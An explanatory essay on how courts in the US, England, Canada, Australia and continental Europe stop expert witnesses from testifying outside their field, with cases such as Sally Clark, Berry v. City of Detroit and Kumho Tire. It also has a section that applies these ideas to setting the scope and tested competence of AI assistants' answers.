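# How courts restrain experts who testify outside their field, and what this suggests for limits on AI answers

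## What does it mean for an expert to testify outside the field, and why does it matter?

An expert witness is someone a court allows to give opinions, not only facts, because of special knowledge. This permission covers only the witness's field. A pathologist may tell a jury what a bruise suggests about a blow, but not whether a contract is binding. An expert who gives an opinion outside the field is straying, and courts have several ways to prevent this or to limit the harm when it happens. People who oversee artificial intelligence now face a similar task. A general-purpose language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text, which answers questions in ordinary prose) will answer questions about medicine, law or plumbing in much the same tone, whether or not anyone has checked its accuracy in each subject.

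### The trial of Sally Clark

In November 1999 a jury in Chester, England, convicted Sally Clark, a solicitor, of murdering her two baby sons. Christopher had died in 1996 at 11 weeks old and Harry in 1998 at 8 weeks. Nobody had noticed a suspicious injury on either child while he was alive, so the case depended on medical evidence, and the doctors disagreed. Professor Roy Meadow, a consultant paediatrician who testified for the prosecution, thought that Harry had not died a natural death, and he also gave the jury a statistic.

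The number concerned sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS, or cot death), the label for a baby's sudden death that nobody can explain. A large government-funded study, for which Meadow was writing the preface, had looked at three risk factors: the mother's age, smoking in the household and the lack of a wage earner. For families with none of them, like the Clarks, it put the risk of one cot death at 1 in 8,543. Prosecution counsel asked about two. Meadow replied that you have to multiply:

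1/8,543 × 1/8,543 = 1/72,982,849, or about 1 in 73 million.

With some 700,000 births a year in England, Wales and Scotland, he added, chance would produce such a pair of deaths about once in a hundred years. Under cross-examination he compared it to backing an 80-to-1 outsider in the Grand National, a horse race, and winning four years running, as the Court of Appeal recounted in *Clark, R v* (2003). (Eighty to the fourth power is about 41 million, so even the comparison was loose.)

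The trouble lies in the multiplication. The chance that two things both happen is the chance of one, times the chance of the other *given that the one has happened*:

P(both) = P(first) × P(second | first)

Meadow multiplied 1 in 8,543 by itself. That is correct only if the deaths are independent, meaning that a family that has lost one baby to cot death runs no higher risk with the next than any similar family. Siblings share genes and a home, so their deaths may well not be independent. If, purely for illustration, one cot death indicates that a family has ten times the usual risk, the second factor becomes about 1 in 854 and the product 1 in 7.3 million. With a hundredfold risk, the product is 1 in 730,000.

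The study's text included a warning that its figures took no account of other factors that might run in families, but the jury saw only the table. Professor Berry, a defence witness and one of the study's four editors, did tell jurors that squaring the figure was an oversimplification. The Royal Statistical Society (2001), the British professional body for statisticians, later said publicly that the figure "has no statistical basis". The Society thought that the error was probably large and that it worked against the defendant. It urged courts to take statistical evidence only from qualified statisticians.

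Even a correct figure would only have been the chance that a family like Clark's loses two babies to cot death. The jury needed the chance that she was innocent, *given* that two babies had died. Lawyers and statisticians call the confusion of these two the prosecutor's fallacy. The Royal Statistical Society explained that avoiding it requires comparing the rival explanations, because double murder is very rare too. If 1 in 73 million is right, then among 730 million families like the Clarks, ten lose two babies to cot death. Suppose that in another five, a number invented for illustration, a parent murders two babies. The parents are then innocent in ten of the fifteen bereaved families. On these numbers, innocence would be twice as likely as guilt before any medical evidence is considered, even though 1 in 73 million sounded like proof of murder.

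The comparison also leaves out the possibility that one of the babies died of an identifiable disease. Clark's first appeal failed in 2000. The judges accepted that the figure did not help with the question the jury had to answer, but they thought the rest of the case overwhelming. They also rejected the complaint that Meadow had gone beyond his expertise, on the basis that his conclusions rested on the medical evidence. The second appeal succeeded in January 2003, mainly on another ground. The pathologist, Alan Williams, had not told the other doctors or the lawyers about laboratory results he knew of, which showed the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* in several of Harry's tissues and in the fluid around the brain and spine, which is normally sterile. A new expert considered infection the most likely cause of death, and a jury that heard this might have acquitted.

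So it is not quite right that the statistics convicted Clark, or that their exposure freed her. The Court of Appeal heard only brief argument about them. It did think that, fully argued, they would probably have been a separate ground for quashing the convictions, and it suspected that the Grand National comparison "may have had a major effect" on the jurors. Nobody can know how large. (Meadow himself later faced a disciplinary case, which he won on appeal, according to the High Court's summary in *Williams v General Medical Council* (2007).)

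### Why courts hear opinions at all

Witnesses normally state facts. The philosopher Mark Satta explains in *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (2022) that in US federal law, an ordinary witness may describe what he or she perceived, such as a man running from the scene of a crime. Drawing conclusions is largely the job of the fact-finder, meaning the jury or a judge sitting without one. English courts start from the same rule. Experts may also give opinions, because the fact-finder sometimes cannot draw the conclusion unaided. According to *A Guide to Expert Testimony for Climate Scientists* (2013), the American test is whether specialised knowledge will assist a fact-finder who lacks it. If special knowledge is the only justification for letting a witness give opinions, it does not justify opinions on matters beyond that knowledge.

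The judge then decides whether the fact-finder may hear the evidence at all (admissibility). If so, the fact-finder decides how much it should count (weight). In Clark's trial, nobody challenged the admissibility of the 1 in 73 million figure. The judge instead tried to limit the weight jurors gave it, warning them that "we do not convict people in these courts on statistics". The Court of Appeal later thought that, had anyone objected, the wisest course would have been to exclude the figure altogether.

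Jurors often cannot tell which parts of an expert's testimony are bad, so courts cannot simply let them hear everything and rely on them to discount those parts. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how someone with no knowledge of a subject can be justified in believing one supposed expert over another, which he called the novice/expert problem. Much of what an expert asserts is what Goldman calls "esoteric", meaning that a novice cannot check whether it is true. The novice has to judge the speaker instead, and Goldman lists five kinds of evidence for doing so: how well each expert answers the other's arguments, whether further experts agree, credentials and other appraisals by people in the field, signs of interest or bias, and past track record. He is wary of smooth delivery, which a coached witness can acquire without knowing more.

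When experts testify outside their field, their credentials stop being good evidence that they are right, and jurors can easily miss this. Meadow's credentials were real, and a juror who reasoned that so distinguished a professor had probably got his sums right was using a sensible rule and was mistaken only about the field. Philip Dawid, in *Sally Clark Appeal*, his statement for the defendant's appeal, cites more than twenty years as a professor of statistics and a special interest in probability as legal evidence. But to see why Dawid's title counts for more on this point than Meadow's, a juror has to notice that the question is now about probability, not babies.

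Philosophers disagree about how well novices can judge experts. In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Neil Levy (2024) argues that using Goldman's criteria well itself takes expertise. For instance, agreement among experts is good evidence only if they are suitably independent of one another, and an outsider can rarely tell whether they are. Satta is more hopeful, arguing that judges, lawyers and jurors can often use a witness's credentials and track record to spot moderate or severe straying outside the witness's field.

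His main example is awkward for the jurors, at least. In 1988 Curtis Weeks, a Texas prisoner with HIV, spat in a guard's face. The state charged him with attempted murder, which required an act that could have caused death. Saliva does not transmit HIV. Yet the court accepted four witnesses as "experts on HIV", among them a psychologist with no medical training and an orthopaedic surgeon who had begun reading about AIDS on her own. Both testified that spitting could infect someone. The defence called a virologist who ran an HIV research programme, and who told the jury that nobody had ever shown transmission by saliva. The jury convicted, and an appeal court upheld the verdict because the jurors had chosen to believe the other side's experts. All the credentials were in the record. Satta's answer is that the judge should have kept the psychologist and the surgeon out, which moves the burden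 from weight to admissibility. That seems right as far as it goes, though judges are usually novices too, a difficulty that *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence* treats as part of the paradox of expert testimony. (Ontario's Goudge Inquiry examined a related failure, in a pathologist's evidence about children's deaths.)

### Trespassing

Nathan Ballantyne's *Epistemic Trespassing* (2018) introduced the wider term for this behaviour. He applies it to people who are competent in one field and pass judgment in another where they are not, such as Linus Pauling, a Nobel-winning chemist who promoted huge doses of vitamin C against cancer. Ballantyne defines a field as a set of questions, sometimes far narrower than an academic discipline, and an expert as someone with enough of the relevant evidence and enough skill to interpret it. He pays particular attention to "hybridized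 questions", which need evidence or skills from more than one field. How likely two natural deaths are in one family is such a question, and Meadow had only the medical expertise for it. Honest experts may usually stray this way, by answering a question on their own topic that demands a different skill.

Mikkel Gerken's narrower term, expert trespassing testimony, covers experts who tell other people their views on matters outside their field. Gerken proposes that when listeners could take them to be speaking as experts, they should say that they are not. Satta thinks this may suit a television interview but not a courtroom. Jurors will remember that the witness was an expert after they have forgotten the disclaimer, and a judge who lets the witness continue signals that the opinion is worth hearing. According to *Trespassing Testimony in Scientific Collaboration* (2023), such testimony can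 be useful among scientists who work together. Much probably depends on whether listeners can check the claim, as colleagues often can but jurors almost never can.

### Scope, demonstrated competence and actual ability in AI

Someone who asks a language model a question is in much the same position as the juror, but has one clue fewer. The juror could tell Meadow's home field from his title, but a general-purpose model has no home field. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls the result a "curse of competence", in which plausible answers on every topic create an illusion of expertise and users cannot easily tell the authoritative answers from the speculative ones.

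For such a system, answering outside its field could mean crossing any of three boundaries, which people easily confuse. In an invented example, a pharmacy chain's website has an assistant built on a general-purpose model. The company instructs it to answer only about medicines and prescriptions. Before launch, staff test it on adult doses and find it accurate enough.

**Scope** is the set of subjects that the deploying organisation permits. A customer's question such as "How do I appeal a parking fine?" is out of scope if the company has decided not to answer it, even if the model could answer it well. *OffTopicEval* (2025) uses the term "operational safety" for a system's ability to accept or refuse such questions appropriately. The company can state its scope in a sentence and change it at will, so scope by itself doesn't show how accurate the model's answers are.

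**Demonstrated competence** covers the kinds of question on which tests have shown the system is accurate enough for its intended use. The question "How much of this cough syrup can I give my four-month-old?" is within scope because it concerns a medicine, but nobody has tested the system on doses for infants. The answer may be right, but the company has no grounds for relying on it.

**Actual ability** is what the system can do. "How much paracetamol will I get if I take this cold remedy with these tablets?" is within scope, and staff tested questions just like it. But the manufacturer changed the recipe last month and the system has only the old one, so it can't give the right total except by luck.

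Meadow's evidence fits the same scheme. Counsel asked for the figure and nobody objected, so he stayed within what the court in practice allowed. But he went outside his demonstrated competence, which was in paediatrics. He also went beyond his actual ability, as his faulty multiplication showed, though a paediatrician who was good at probability might have got it right.

Ability can't be observed directly, so a test score is an inference about it, as Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position*. A system may fail a test and still have the ability. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites findings that models which fail when asked plainly often succeed with better prompting and tools, and that on some tasks such help makes more difference than a newer version of the model. This is why tests are commonly thought to show only the minimum a system can do, a view that *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) takes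 as its starting point. A good score can also mislead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a model may have memorised a test's answers, and that laboratory tests often overstate how useful a system will be in real settings.

How much either error matters depends on what the overseer (whoever is responsible for checking and limiting the system) wants to know. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) distinguishes average performance from best-case performance, which is what a system can achieve with ample resources and help getting past incidental failures. Someone worried about dangerous capabilities needs to know the best case, but the pharmacy needs to know how often an ordinary customer gets a correct answer at the first attempt, and a single success is little evidence of that. So for deciding which questions a system should answer,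 the closest equivalent to a witness's field is demonstrated competence at a stated kind of question for a stated use. This limit will exclude some questions that the system would have answered well, just as a court that restricts paediatricians to paediatrics will occasionally exclude one who understands statistics.

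## How does a court decide what a witness is qualified to say?

To keep an expert witness within their field, a court has to find out what the witness knows and then decide which of their planned opinions that knowledge supports. In the United States, England, Canada and Australia, the parties usually hire the experts, and the judge decides both points during the case. Many courts in continental Europe choose experts from an official register, so someone else has done much of the checking before the case begins.

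### From the report to the ruling

In an American case, each side first discloses to the other which experts it will call and what they will say. It normally does this before trial by handing over a report and a CV, which the opponent can then compare. Failing to disclose testimony is risky. Law360's *Court Scraps $2.7M Crash Verdict Over Doc's Trial Testimony* describes a Florida appeal court throwing out an award because the trial judge had allowed undisclosed expert testimony. In civil cases, the opponent can often also question the expert under oath at a deposition before trial.

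At trial, the lawyer who called the witness asks about the witness's degrees, jobs and publications, then offers the witness as an expert in a named subject. The UNC School of Government's manual for North Carolina prosecutors, *Reliability, Admissibility, and Daubert* (2023), gives the formula "as an expert in the field of X" and advises prosecutors to agree on X with the witness beforehand.

The other side may then conduct a voir dire, questioning the witness about qualifications before the witness gives any opinion. An Indiana University course page on evidence gives a fictional example from the film *My Cousin Vinny*. The prosecutor objects that he knows nothing of Miss Vito's qualifications as an expert on cars and asks to voir dire her, and the judge lets him. After the questioning, the opponent may object, and the judge rules. In federal courts, the side calling the witness has to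 show that the witness is more likely than not qualified.

A ruling at this stage can easily come too early, because the judge can see that a witness has trained in forensic psychiatry but can't tell whether a question that nobody has asked yet belongs to that field. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeal court for Michigan and three other states, made this point in *Berry v. City of Detroit* (1994) and advised trial judges not to give a witness a general seal of approval. Lawyers don't have to formally offer a witness as an expert under federal procedure, though some state courts expect it. The committee responsible for the federal rule on experts also worried that a judge who calls a witness an "expert" in front of a jury may inadvertently put the court's "stamp of authority" on whatever the witness says next.

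Opponents often skip the voir dire and concede that the witness is qualified, mostly because they expect to lose. According to the law firm Fish & Richardson, challenges to qualifications are fairly common but don't often keep a witness out, partly because lawyers choose their experts carefully and partly because the other side can show the jury any gaps in the witness's qualifications. A failed challenge may also give the witness a second chance to describe an impressive career.

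But conceding a witness's qualifications can cause problems later. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) points out that a federal judge need not make findings about an expert unless somebody objects. Without an objection, the court may never decide where the witness's field ends, and the lawyer will have no ruling to cite if the witness later testifies outside it. Appeal courts are also generally less receptive to complaints that nobody raised at trial. A more careful opponent would concede only what the CV supports, for instance by accepting a witness as an engineer while objecting in advance to any opinion about medicine.

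### What the tests ask

The U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023), the federal rule on expert witnesses, covers anyone qualified by "knowledge, skill, experience, training, or education". Any one of the five can be enough. The drafting committee had in mind physicians and architects, but also bankers and landowners who testify about land values. North Carolina has adopted the same words. The UNC School of Government cites an appeal there in which the trial judge was wrong to exclude a computer expert who had worked in the field for years but had no formal training in forensic analysis. The state's highest court has compared an organic chemist, who can explain what flour, eggs and sugar do at 350 degrees, with a career baker who has no formal education but is probably the better witness on how to bake a cake.

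Canada's test comes from *R v Mohan*, a 1994 Supreme Court decision. Expert evidence must be relevant and necessary, no other rule may exclude it, and it must come from a "properly qualified expert". To meet the last requirement, the party calling the witness must show that the witness has special knowledge of the matters on which they will testify. Being a doctor is therefore not enough for every medical question. Two doctors in the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Marquard (D.)* (1993), for example, were qualified experts, but not on burns. How a witness acquired the special knowledge doesn't matter, according to an Ontario judge quoted in *What is the test for a witness to be qualified*, by the legal research company Alexi. Canadian courts have since added that a properly qualified expert must also be willing and able to give impartial, independent and unbiased evidence, according to the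 Criminal Law Notebook. American courts mostly leave bias to cross-examination.

In *Regina v Bonython*, decided in South Australia in 1984, Chief Justice King divided the problem into two questions. The first is whether the subject is suitable for expert opinion. It is suitable if an ordinary person could not form a sound judgment without help, and if it belongs to a body of knowledge that is organised or recognised well enough for a court to rely on. The second is whether the witness has learned enough about the subject, by study or experience, for the opinion to be of value. English lawyers also use this outline, and Vaidya (2020), in *A Practical Guide to the Use of Expert Evidence in Criminal Cases*, calls it helpful.

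Most of Australia has moved to a statutory test since 1995. The witness must have specialised knowledge based on training, study or experience, and the opinion must be "wholly or substantially" based on that knowledge. The second requirement means a court has to examine the basis of the opinion as well as the witness's qualifications. In *Honeysett v The Queen* (2014), prosecutors called an anatomist to describe physical characteristics shared by the offender and the accused, both of whom he had seen in images. Nobody doubted that he knew anatomy, but the High Court of Australia held his opinion inadmissible because it was based on his impression of the images, which jurors could also look at, and not on his anatomical knowledge.

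### Registers

German courts commonly appoint experts from registers. Chambers of commerce, crafts, architects and engineers examine applicants, look at samples of their work and swear them in, usually for five years at a time. The registers cover some 200 to 300 fields, according to the German pages of the European e-Justice Portal's *Find an expert*. Criminal courts should appoint experts from outside the register only in special circumstances. Doctors, however, do not need to be publicly appointed.

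In France, the appeal courts keep regional lists of experts, and the Cour de cassation, the highest ordinary court, keeps a national one. Newly listed experts reapply after three years and then every five, according to the European e-Justice Portal. Each list follows an official catalogue of specialisms, and experts applying for honorary status may not change its labels or codes, according to one Cour d'appel (2023). Experts who want to extend their registration when they renew it must also file a first-time application, according to the Cour d'appel de Riom's *Dossier de candidature à la réinscription quinquennale* (2024). Criminal courts must normally choose an expert from a list or explain why they did not, according to another Cour d'appel (2023) application pack.

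The Dutch register for criminal cases, the NRGD, draws its boundaries in the most detail. It was created after several serious miscarriages of justice, according to a speaker in Forensic Focus' *Educating Judges, Prosecutors And Lawyers In The Use Of Digital Forensic Experts*. Its board defines a field, including what lies outside it, before assessing applicants. For firearms examiners, the NRGD's *Standards Forensic Weapon and Ammunition Examination* (2016) lists three disciplines: comparing the marks on bullets and cartridge cases, testing weapons for faults, and ballistics. Gunshot residue, explosives and pathology are separate fields. An experienced applicant must have reported at least 20 examinations a year for five years, all reviewed by colleagues. These must include at least 90 comparison reports, at least five on weapon faults and at least five on ballistics. Applicants must also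 know enough about neighbouring fields to answer questions about what those fields can and can't establish.

Registers have one clear advantage over a ruling at trial, because specialists, rather than a novice judge, can assess the expert. But they assess an applicant's expertise in a field, years before anyone has asked the question that will decide a case.

Dutch courts rely heavily on the quality guarantees of the bodies that run the expert registers, according to the European e-Justice Portal. Judges usually accept the view of an expert they have appointed, and cross-examination is unusual. Dutch trials therefore have fewer safeguards than American ones against a mistaken registration or a registered expert who testifies outside their field. The NRGD can now leave part of the testing to accredited institutions that train their own experts, with an NRGD delegate on the panel, but it still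 fully assesses every expert itself at least once (NRGD, 2025).

### How narrow is a field?

*Berry* began in 1987, when a Detroit police officer shot Lee Berry in the back. Berry's mother sued the city, arguing among other things that its lax discipline of officers led to shootings like this one, and a jury awarded her $6 million. Her expert, Frederick Postill, had a sociology degree and had worked as a deputy sheriff, then served four years as an elected sheriff and later gave seminars on police management. The trial judge accepted him as an expert in "proper police policies and practices".

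The Sixth Circuit answered that there is no such field. It compared the trial judge's ruling to declaring a lawyer an expert in "the law", when a divorce lawyer knows no more about patents than anyone else. Qualifications count only if they provide "a foundation for a witness to answer a specific question". Here the question was whether failing to discipline some officers changes how thousands of others behave.

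The judges didn't require a degree in the subject. They wrote that an aeronautical engineer could explain how a bumblebee flies without ever having seen one, and that a beekeeper who had watched enough bumblebees could testify that they always take off into the wind. Postill could at best qualify through experience, as the beekeeper did. But he offered no figures from his years as sheriff on whether stricter discipline had reduced the use of force, and the only experience of discipline in the trial record was that he had been fired twice as a deputy by the sheriff at the time. The court reversed the judgment against the city, although it also thought the evidence as a whole was too weak to show the deliberate indifference that the law required.

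A more ordinary case is *Mountaineers Foundation v The Mountaineers*, which a federal court in Washington state decided in April 2022. The law firm Taft describes it in *Court Grants Motion to Exclude Expert Witness Testimony*. The two organisations were arguing over donations, and The Mountaineers hired Drew Voth to assess damages. His report also said that donors had meant their gifts for The Mountaineers, relying partly on a survey sent in tens of thousands of emails. At his deposition, Voth agreed that he was not a survey expert and did not write expert reports on likelihood of confusion. The judge excluded his opinions on donor intent and the survey.

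Voth understandably addressed whether donors were confused, because a damages calculation depends on the answer. If no donor was confused, the foundation lost nothing. He could presumably have assumed that they were not confused, calculated the loss on that basis, and left someone else to prove the assumption.

The hardest limit to enforce is the one between explaining how a type of injury happens and saying what caused a particular person's injury. In a Florida case, Elizabeth Clark sued Kermit and Evelyn Hahn after a car accident, and the Hahns called Calum McRae, an expert in biomechanics (the engineering of forces on the body). Before trial, they disclosed that he would discuss the forces in the accident and compare them with Clark's alleged injuries. Clark asked the judge to exclude medical opinions because McRae was not a doctor, and the Hahns' lawyers assured the court that he did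 not intend to give any. When she objected again during his testimony, the judge ruled that McRae could discuss forces and how injuries of this kind happen, but not the cause of Clark's own injuries. The next question was about the forces on "Ms. Clark's spine". McRae answered that this accident would not have produced what it takes to herniate a disc in the neck of someone of her height and weight in that vehicle. Clark objected, without success, and the jury found that she had no permanent injury.

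In December 2024, Florida's Fifth District Court of Appeal ordered a new trial in *Elizabeth Clark v. Kermit Hahn and Evelyn Hahn*. An engineer, McRae, had given an opinion about a person of Clark's height and weight in Clark's vehicle, and the court reasoned that this person was Clark. Engineers can't give such an opinion because they lack the training to identify how much force a particular person can tolerate, or which conditions that person already had. Three other courts had already imposed the same limit on McRae. In *Mattek v. White* (1997), Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal also ordered a new trial after a physicist told the jury that a driver had no permanent injury. Despite these rulings and the lawyers' promise to respect the limit, a slight change of wording was enough to get McRae's opinion past the trial judge. *Limitations to Expert Testimony* (2025), a commentary by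 the defence firm Marshall Dennehey, recommends comparing an expert's training with the expected testimony and objecting in good time. Clark did object in time, which is largely why she could appeal.

The line may also have a limited effect. If McRae had said only that such a crash doesn't herniate a typical person's discs, most jurors would have concluded that it didn't herniate Clark's. But Clark's lawyer could then have asked whether Clark was typical, and McRae would have had to leave that question to a doctor.

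Other American judges define fields much more loosely. FindLaw's *Pineda v. Ford Motor Co* (2008) summarises a decision by the Third Circuit, the federal appeal court for Pennsylvania and its neighbours. A car technician was injured when the rear glass of a Ford Explorer shattered, and the trial judge excluded his expert witness. The appeal court held that this was a mistake, because a witness can be qualified without being the "best qualified". The same court had earlier ruled it an error to exclude someone merely for lacking "the specialization that the court considers most appropriate", and a New Jersey federal court quoted that ruling in 2024, according to the citation database Go Syfert. On this view, a judge asks whether the witness has enough relevant knowledge to be useful, and leaves the jury to decide how much any gaps weaken the testimony.

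Courts avoid defining fields narrowly because that would exclude useful generalists. *Expert Witnesses and Scientific Evidence*, a Michigan Courts handbook for judges, cites a surgeon who had treated a victim and testified that the wound came from a knife. The defence complained that he lacked a medical examiner's qualifications, but he had seen the wound, and trauma surgeons see many. In a 1977 case that Fish & Richardson mention, a paediatrician with a pharmacology degree could testify about obesity drugs although he had never treated obese patients. If every question needed its own specialist, trials would cost more, the poorer side would suffer most, and on some questions there would be nobody to call.

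These two lines of cases conflict less than they seem to. The Third Circuit did not want witnesses who know enough to be excluded because someone else knows more, whereas the Sixth Circuit thought Postill knew no more than the jurors about the question he was answering. The two lines differ on witnesses in between, such as the paediatrician. Admitting them and letting jurors weigh the gaps in their expertise assumes that jurors will notice those gaps and discount the opinion, and the trial of Curtis Weeks, the prisoner with HIV, is a reason to doubt that. But if judges excluded a witness whenever a closer specialist existed, they could exclude nearly everyone.

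The Florida court's reasoning suggests a better way to decide. The court named what the answer depended on, Clark's own tolerance and medical history, and explained why an engineer wouldn't know it. An objector who can't name any such missing knowledge is probably objecting only to the witness's job title. The 2023 amendment to Rule 702 doesn't settle the question. It stressed that judges must themselves find the rule's requirements met before the jury hears the opinion, but a witness who meets them can still have gaps in knowledge. According to Go Syfert's *Hendrix v. Evenflo Co*, a federal court in Florida was still repeating in June 2024 that gaps generally don't exclude an expert who is "at least minimally qualified".

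### One witness, five opinions

Suppose police find a man dead in his kitchen with a gunshot wound and a pistol beside him. The accused says the dead man dropped the pistol and it went off. The prosecution calls a firearms examiner, whose field is exactly the one the NRGD defines, and hopes to get five opinions.

| Proposed opinion | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The cartridge case on the floor came from this pistol. | Allowed | Comparing such marks is the examiner's main work, with at least 90 recent reports behind it. |
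| This pistol does not fire when someone drops it. | Allowed | Testing weapons for accidental firing is within the field. |
| At that range, a bullet like this can kill. | Allowed | Ballistics includes test shots into simulated tissue. |
| This bullet killed him. | Barred | The cause of death is a question for a pathologist. |
| Residue on the accused's sleeve shows that he fired the pistol. | Barred | Gunshot residue is a separate field. |

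The Florida line separates the third opinion from the fourth. The third is about what a bullet does to tissue in general, while the fourth is about whether the bullet killed this man. That depends on his body, since he may, for example, have already died of a heart attack.

The defence should use its voir dire on the second opinion. That opinion is within the examiner's field and the whole defence depends on it, yet an examiner can register with only five reports on weapon faults in five years. A gunsmith might well be the better witness on that point, but would probably not be allowed to give the first opinion. A case note from CSAFE, an American centre for forensic statistics, describes such a witness, an expert in repairing firearms who had never matched a shell of unknown origin to a particular weapon. The court held that identification was outside his expertise.

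The fifth ruling could change with the examiner's history. An American judge would look at everything the witness had learned, so an examiner who had also spent years analysing residue might be allowed to give that opinion too. On the Dutch register, the same person would need a second registration to count as a registered expert on residue.

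## Must an expert be reliable on the exact question, or only in the field?

A witness can know a subject well without having a sound basis for a particular opinion about it. The firearms examiner in the kitchen shooting might have the right registration but misread the marks on this cartridge case, or use a method that nobody has properly tested. For much of the twentieth century, American judges rarely checked for such problems. They checked credentials, and for new scientific techniques many followed *Frye v. United States*, a 1923 appeal decision, and asked whether specialists generally accepted the technique. In three cases between 1993 and 1999, the US Supreme Court shifted the test from the witness to the opinion itself.

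### From Bendectin to a burst tyre

*Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) concerned Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. Two children born with serious birth defects sued the manufacturer. The manufacturer's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies covering over 130,000 patients, and none had found that the drug caused malformations. The families responded with eight well-credentialed experts, who relied on laboratory and animal experiments, the drug's chemical structure, and an unpublished reanalysis of the human studies. The trial judge excluded their evidence because specialists did not generally accept their approach.

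The Supreme Court held that Rule 702 had replaced the general acceptance test. Trial judges now had to make sure for themselves that scientific evidence was relevant and reliable, and the Court suggested some questions to ask:

- Can anyone test the theory or technique, and has anyone done so?
- Have other specialists reviewed it, and has it appeared in print?
- How often does it give wrong answers, and do any standards control its use?
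- Do specialists in the field generally accept it?

This test was in principle looser than *Frye*, since general acceptance became one factor among several. But the families still lost when the case went back to the appeal court. The judges excluded their experts again, partly because the experts had formed their opinions for lawsuits rather than in their own research.

*Daubert* also required judges to assess an expert's methods, not the conclusions. The U.S. Supreme Court questioned that distinction four years later in *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997). Robert Joiner, an electrician in Thomasville, Georgia, often had to put his hands and arms into the oil that cooled the city's transformers. Some of the oil turned out to contain PCBs, a hazardous group of industrial chemicals. Joiner, who had smoked for about eight years, developed lung cancer. He claimed that PCBs had brought on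 a cancer he would otherwise have developed much later, if at all.

His experts cited research in which infant mice developed tumours, but the researchers had injected the mice with massive doses, and the mice had a different type of cancer. The experts also cited four studies of people. Researchers studying an Italian factory found more lung cancer deaths than expected but declined to link them to PCBs. The excess at a Monsanto plant was not statistically significant. A Norwegian study was about mineral oil and never mentioned PCBs, and the people in a Japanese study had also swallowed toxic rice oil. The Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion when there is "too great an analytical gap" between it and the data. A judge need not admit an opinion that is connected to the evidence only by the expert's say-so.

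Justice Stevens disagreed with this part of the decision. Joiner's experts had weighed all the studies together, as the Environmental Protection Agency does when it assesses risks, and had never claimed that any one was enough. The trial judge had rejected the studies one at a time. Stevens had a point statistically. Suppose that four independent studies each find an increase that chance alone would produce one time in ten. None is convincing by itself, but under a standard method of combining them, chance alone would produce results this strong only about one time in 190. This works only if all four studies measure the effect of the same exposure, and the Norwegian and Japanese studies apparently did not. That leaves the two factory studies, in which Stevens himself thought an expert could reasonably find some support.

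In *Joiner*, the Court also held that appeal courts may overturn a trial judge's ruling on an expert only for abuse of discretion. As Stevens noted, the Court did not say that admitting Joiner's experts would have been wrong. Two judges could therefore rule in opposite ways on the same witness, and an appeal court could uphold both decisions.

The third case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kumho Tire Company, Ltd. v. Carmichael* (1999), is the most important for witnesses who stay in their own field. In July 1993 a rear tyre on Patrick Carmichael's minivan blew out, and a passenger died in the crash. The family sued the tyre's maker and distributor. Their expert, Dennis Carlson, had a master's degree in mechanical engineering and had worked at Michelin for ten years, and nobody doubted his qualifications.

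Carlson reasoned by elimination. The tread had separated from the body of the tyre, which ordinarily happens because of either a defect or heat built up by driving on the tyre while it is underinflated or overloaded. Such abuse leaves four signs: more wear at the tyre's shoulder than at its centre, a groove where the tyre's edge presses on the wheel, discoloured sidewalls, and marks on the wheel's rim. If Carlson found fewer than two of these signs, he concluded that the tyre was defective.

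Carlson conceded that this tyre had all four signs to a limited degree, but he judged each one insignificant. The tyre was also bald in places and had two badly repaired punctures. Carlson thought he could read tiny differences in wear, yet he could not tell from the wear whether the tyre had travelled 10,000 miles or 50,000. In an earlier signed report, he had relied only on the rim marks to rule out abuse, and he first inspected the tyre itself on the morning of his deposition.

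The Supreme Court upheld his exclusion. Everyone accepted that experts can often recognise an abused tyre by sight and touch, but the question before the trial judge "was specific, not general". The judge had to decide whether Carlson could reliably find the cause of this particular tyre's failure by his method, and nothing in the record indicated that other tyre experts used his two-sign rule. The Court wanted experts to be as rigorous in the courtroom as in their ordinary work, and nobody had argued that Carlson would have told Michelin the same thing on the same grounds.

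*Kumho Tire* also extended *Daubert* from scientists to every kind of expert, though judges may choose which of *Daubert*'s questions to ask. Peer review means little for a perfume tester who can tell 140 odours apart at a sniff, but a judge can still ask whether others in the trade would accept how the tester prepares. Acceptance within a field doesn't show that testimony is reliable if the field itself is unreliable, as astrology is.

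Someone could have tested Carlson's rule quite cheaply by running some tyres underinflated and others properly inflated, then asking him to sort them without knowing which were which. That would test an ability much narrower than expertise in mechanical engineering, or even in tyres. Test scores for language models usually cover something far broader, such as medicine, so by this standard a court that had only the scores would still lack most of what it would want to know about one answer.

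### Borrowed conclusions and ballpark figures

Experts routinely rely on other people's expertise. A court would not object that a physician who diagnoses pneumonia from a radiologist's report has gone outside her field. The difficulty arises when the parties dispute the part that the expert took from someone else.

In 1981 the city of Elkhart, Indiana, discovered industrial solvents in one of its well fields. Dura, whose predecessor's plant stood across the street, faced a claim for the clean-up cost and sued another manufacturer, CTS, for a share. CTS's plant was 3,000 feet away. Its groundwater could have contributed only if, some twenty years before the court ruled, the plant lay within the wells' capture zone, the area from which water flows towards them. Nobody could still measure the zone's earlier extent, so estimating it required a computer model. Dura's only expert, the hydrogeologist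 Nicholas Valkenburg, said that the plant was inside the zone. But he admitted that he was not an expert in such models and that colleagues had built this one.

The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld his exclusion. In *Dura Automotive Systems of Indiana, Inc. v. CTS Corporation* (2002), Judge Posner wrote that a scientist may not be "the mouthpiece of a scientist in a different specialty". The modellers had made many professional judgments in adapting the model to the past, and Posner expected them to use any leeway in Dura's favour because their firm was working for Dura. Somebody had to be able to defend those choices under questioning. The modellers had provided sworn statements, but six months after the deadline.

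Judge Wood dissented. She argued that if every expert must bring the specialists he or she relied on, those specialists will have to bring theirs, down to the technician who chose the test tube. CTS had called no expert to say that the software was unsuitable, and in her view the dispute was really about the inputs. When the modellers ran the software with the government's figures, CTS's plant fell outside the capture zone, as the government's consultants had found. It fell inside once Valkenburg raised the pumping rate from 5 to 6 million gallons a day and changed two other inputs. Those were a hydrogeologist's decisions, and he could defend them himself.

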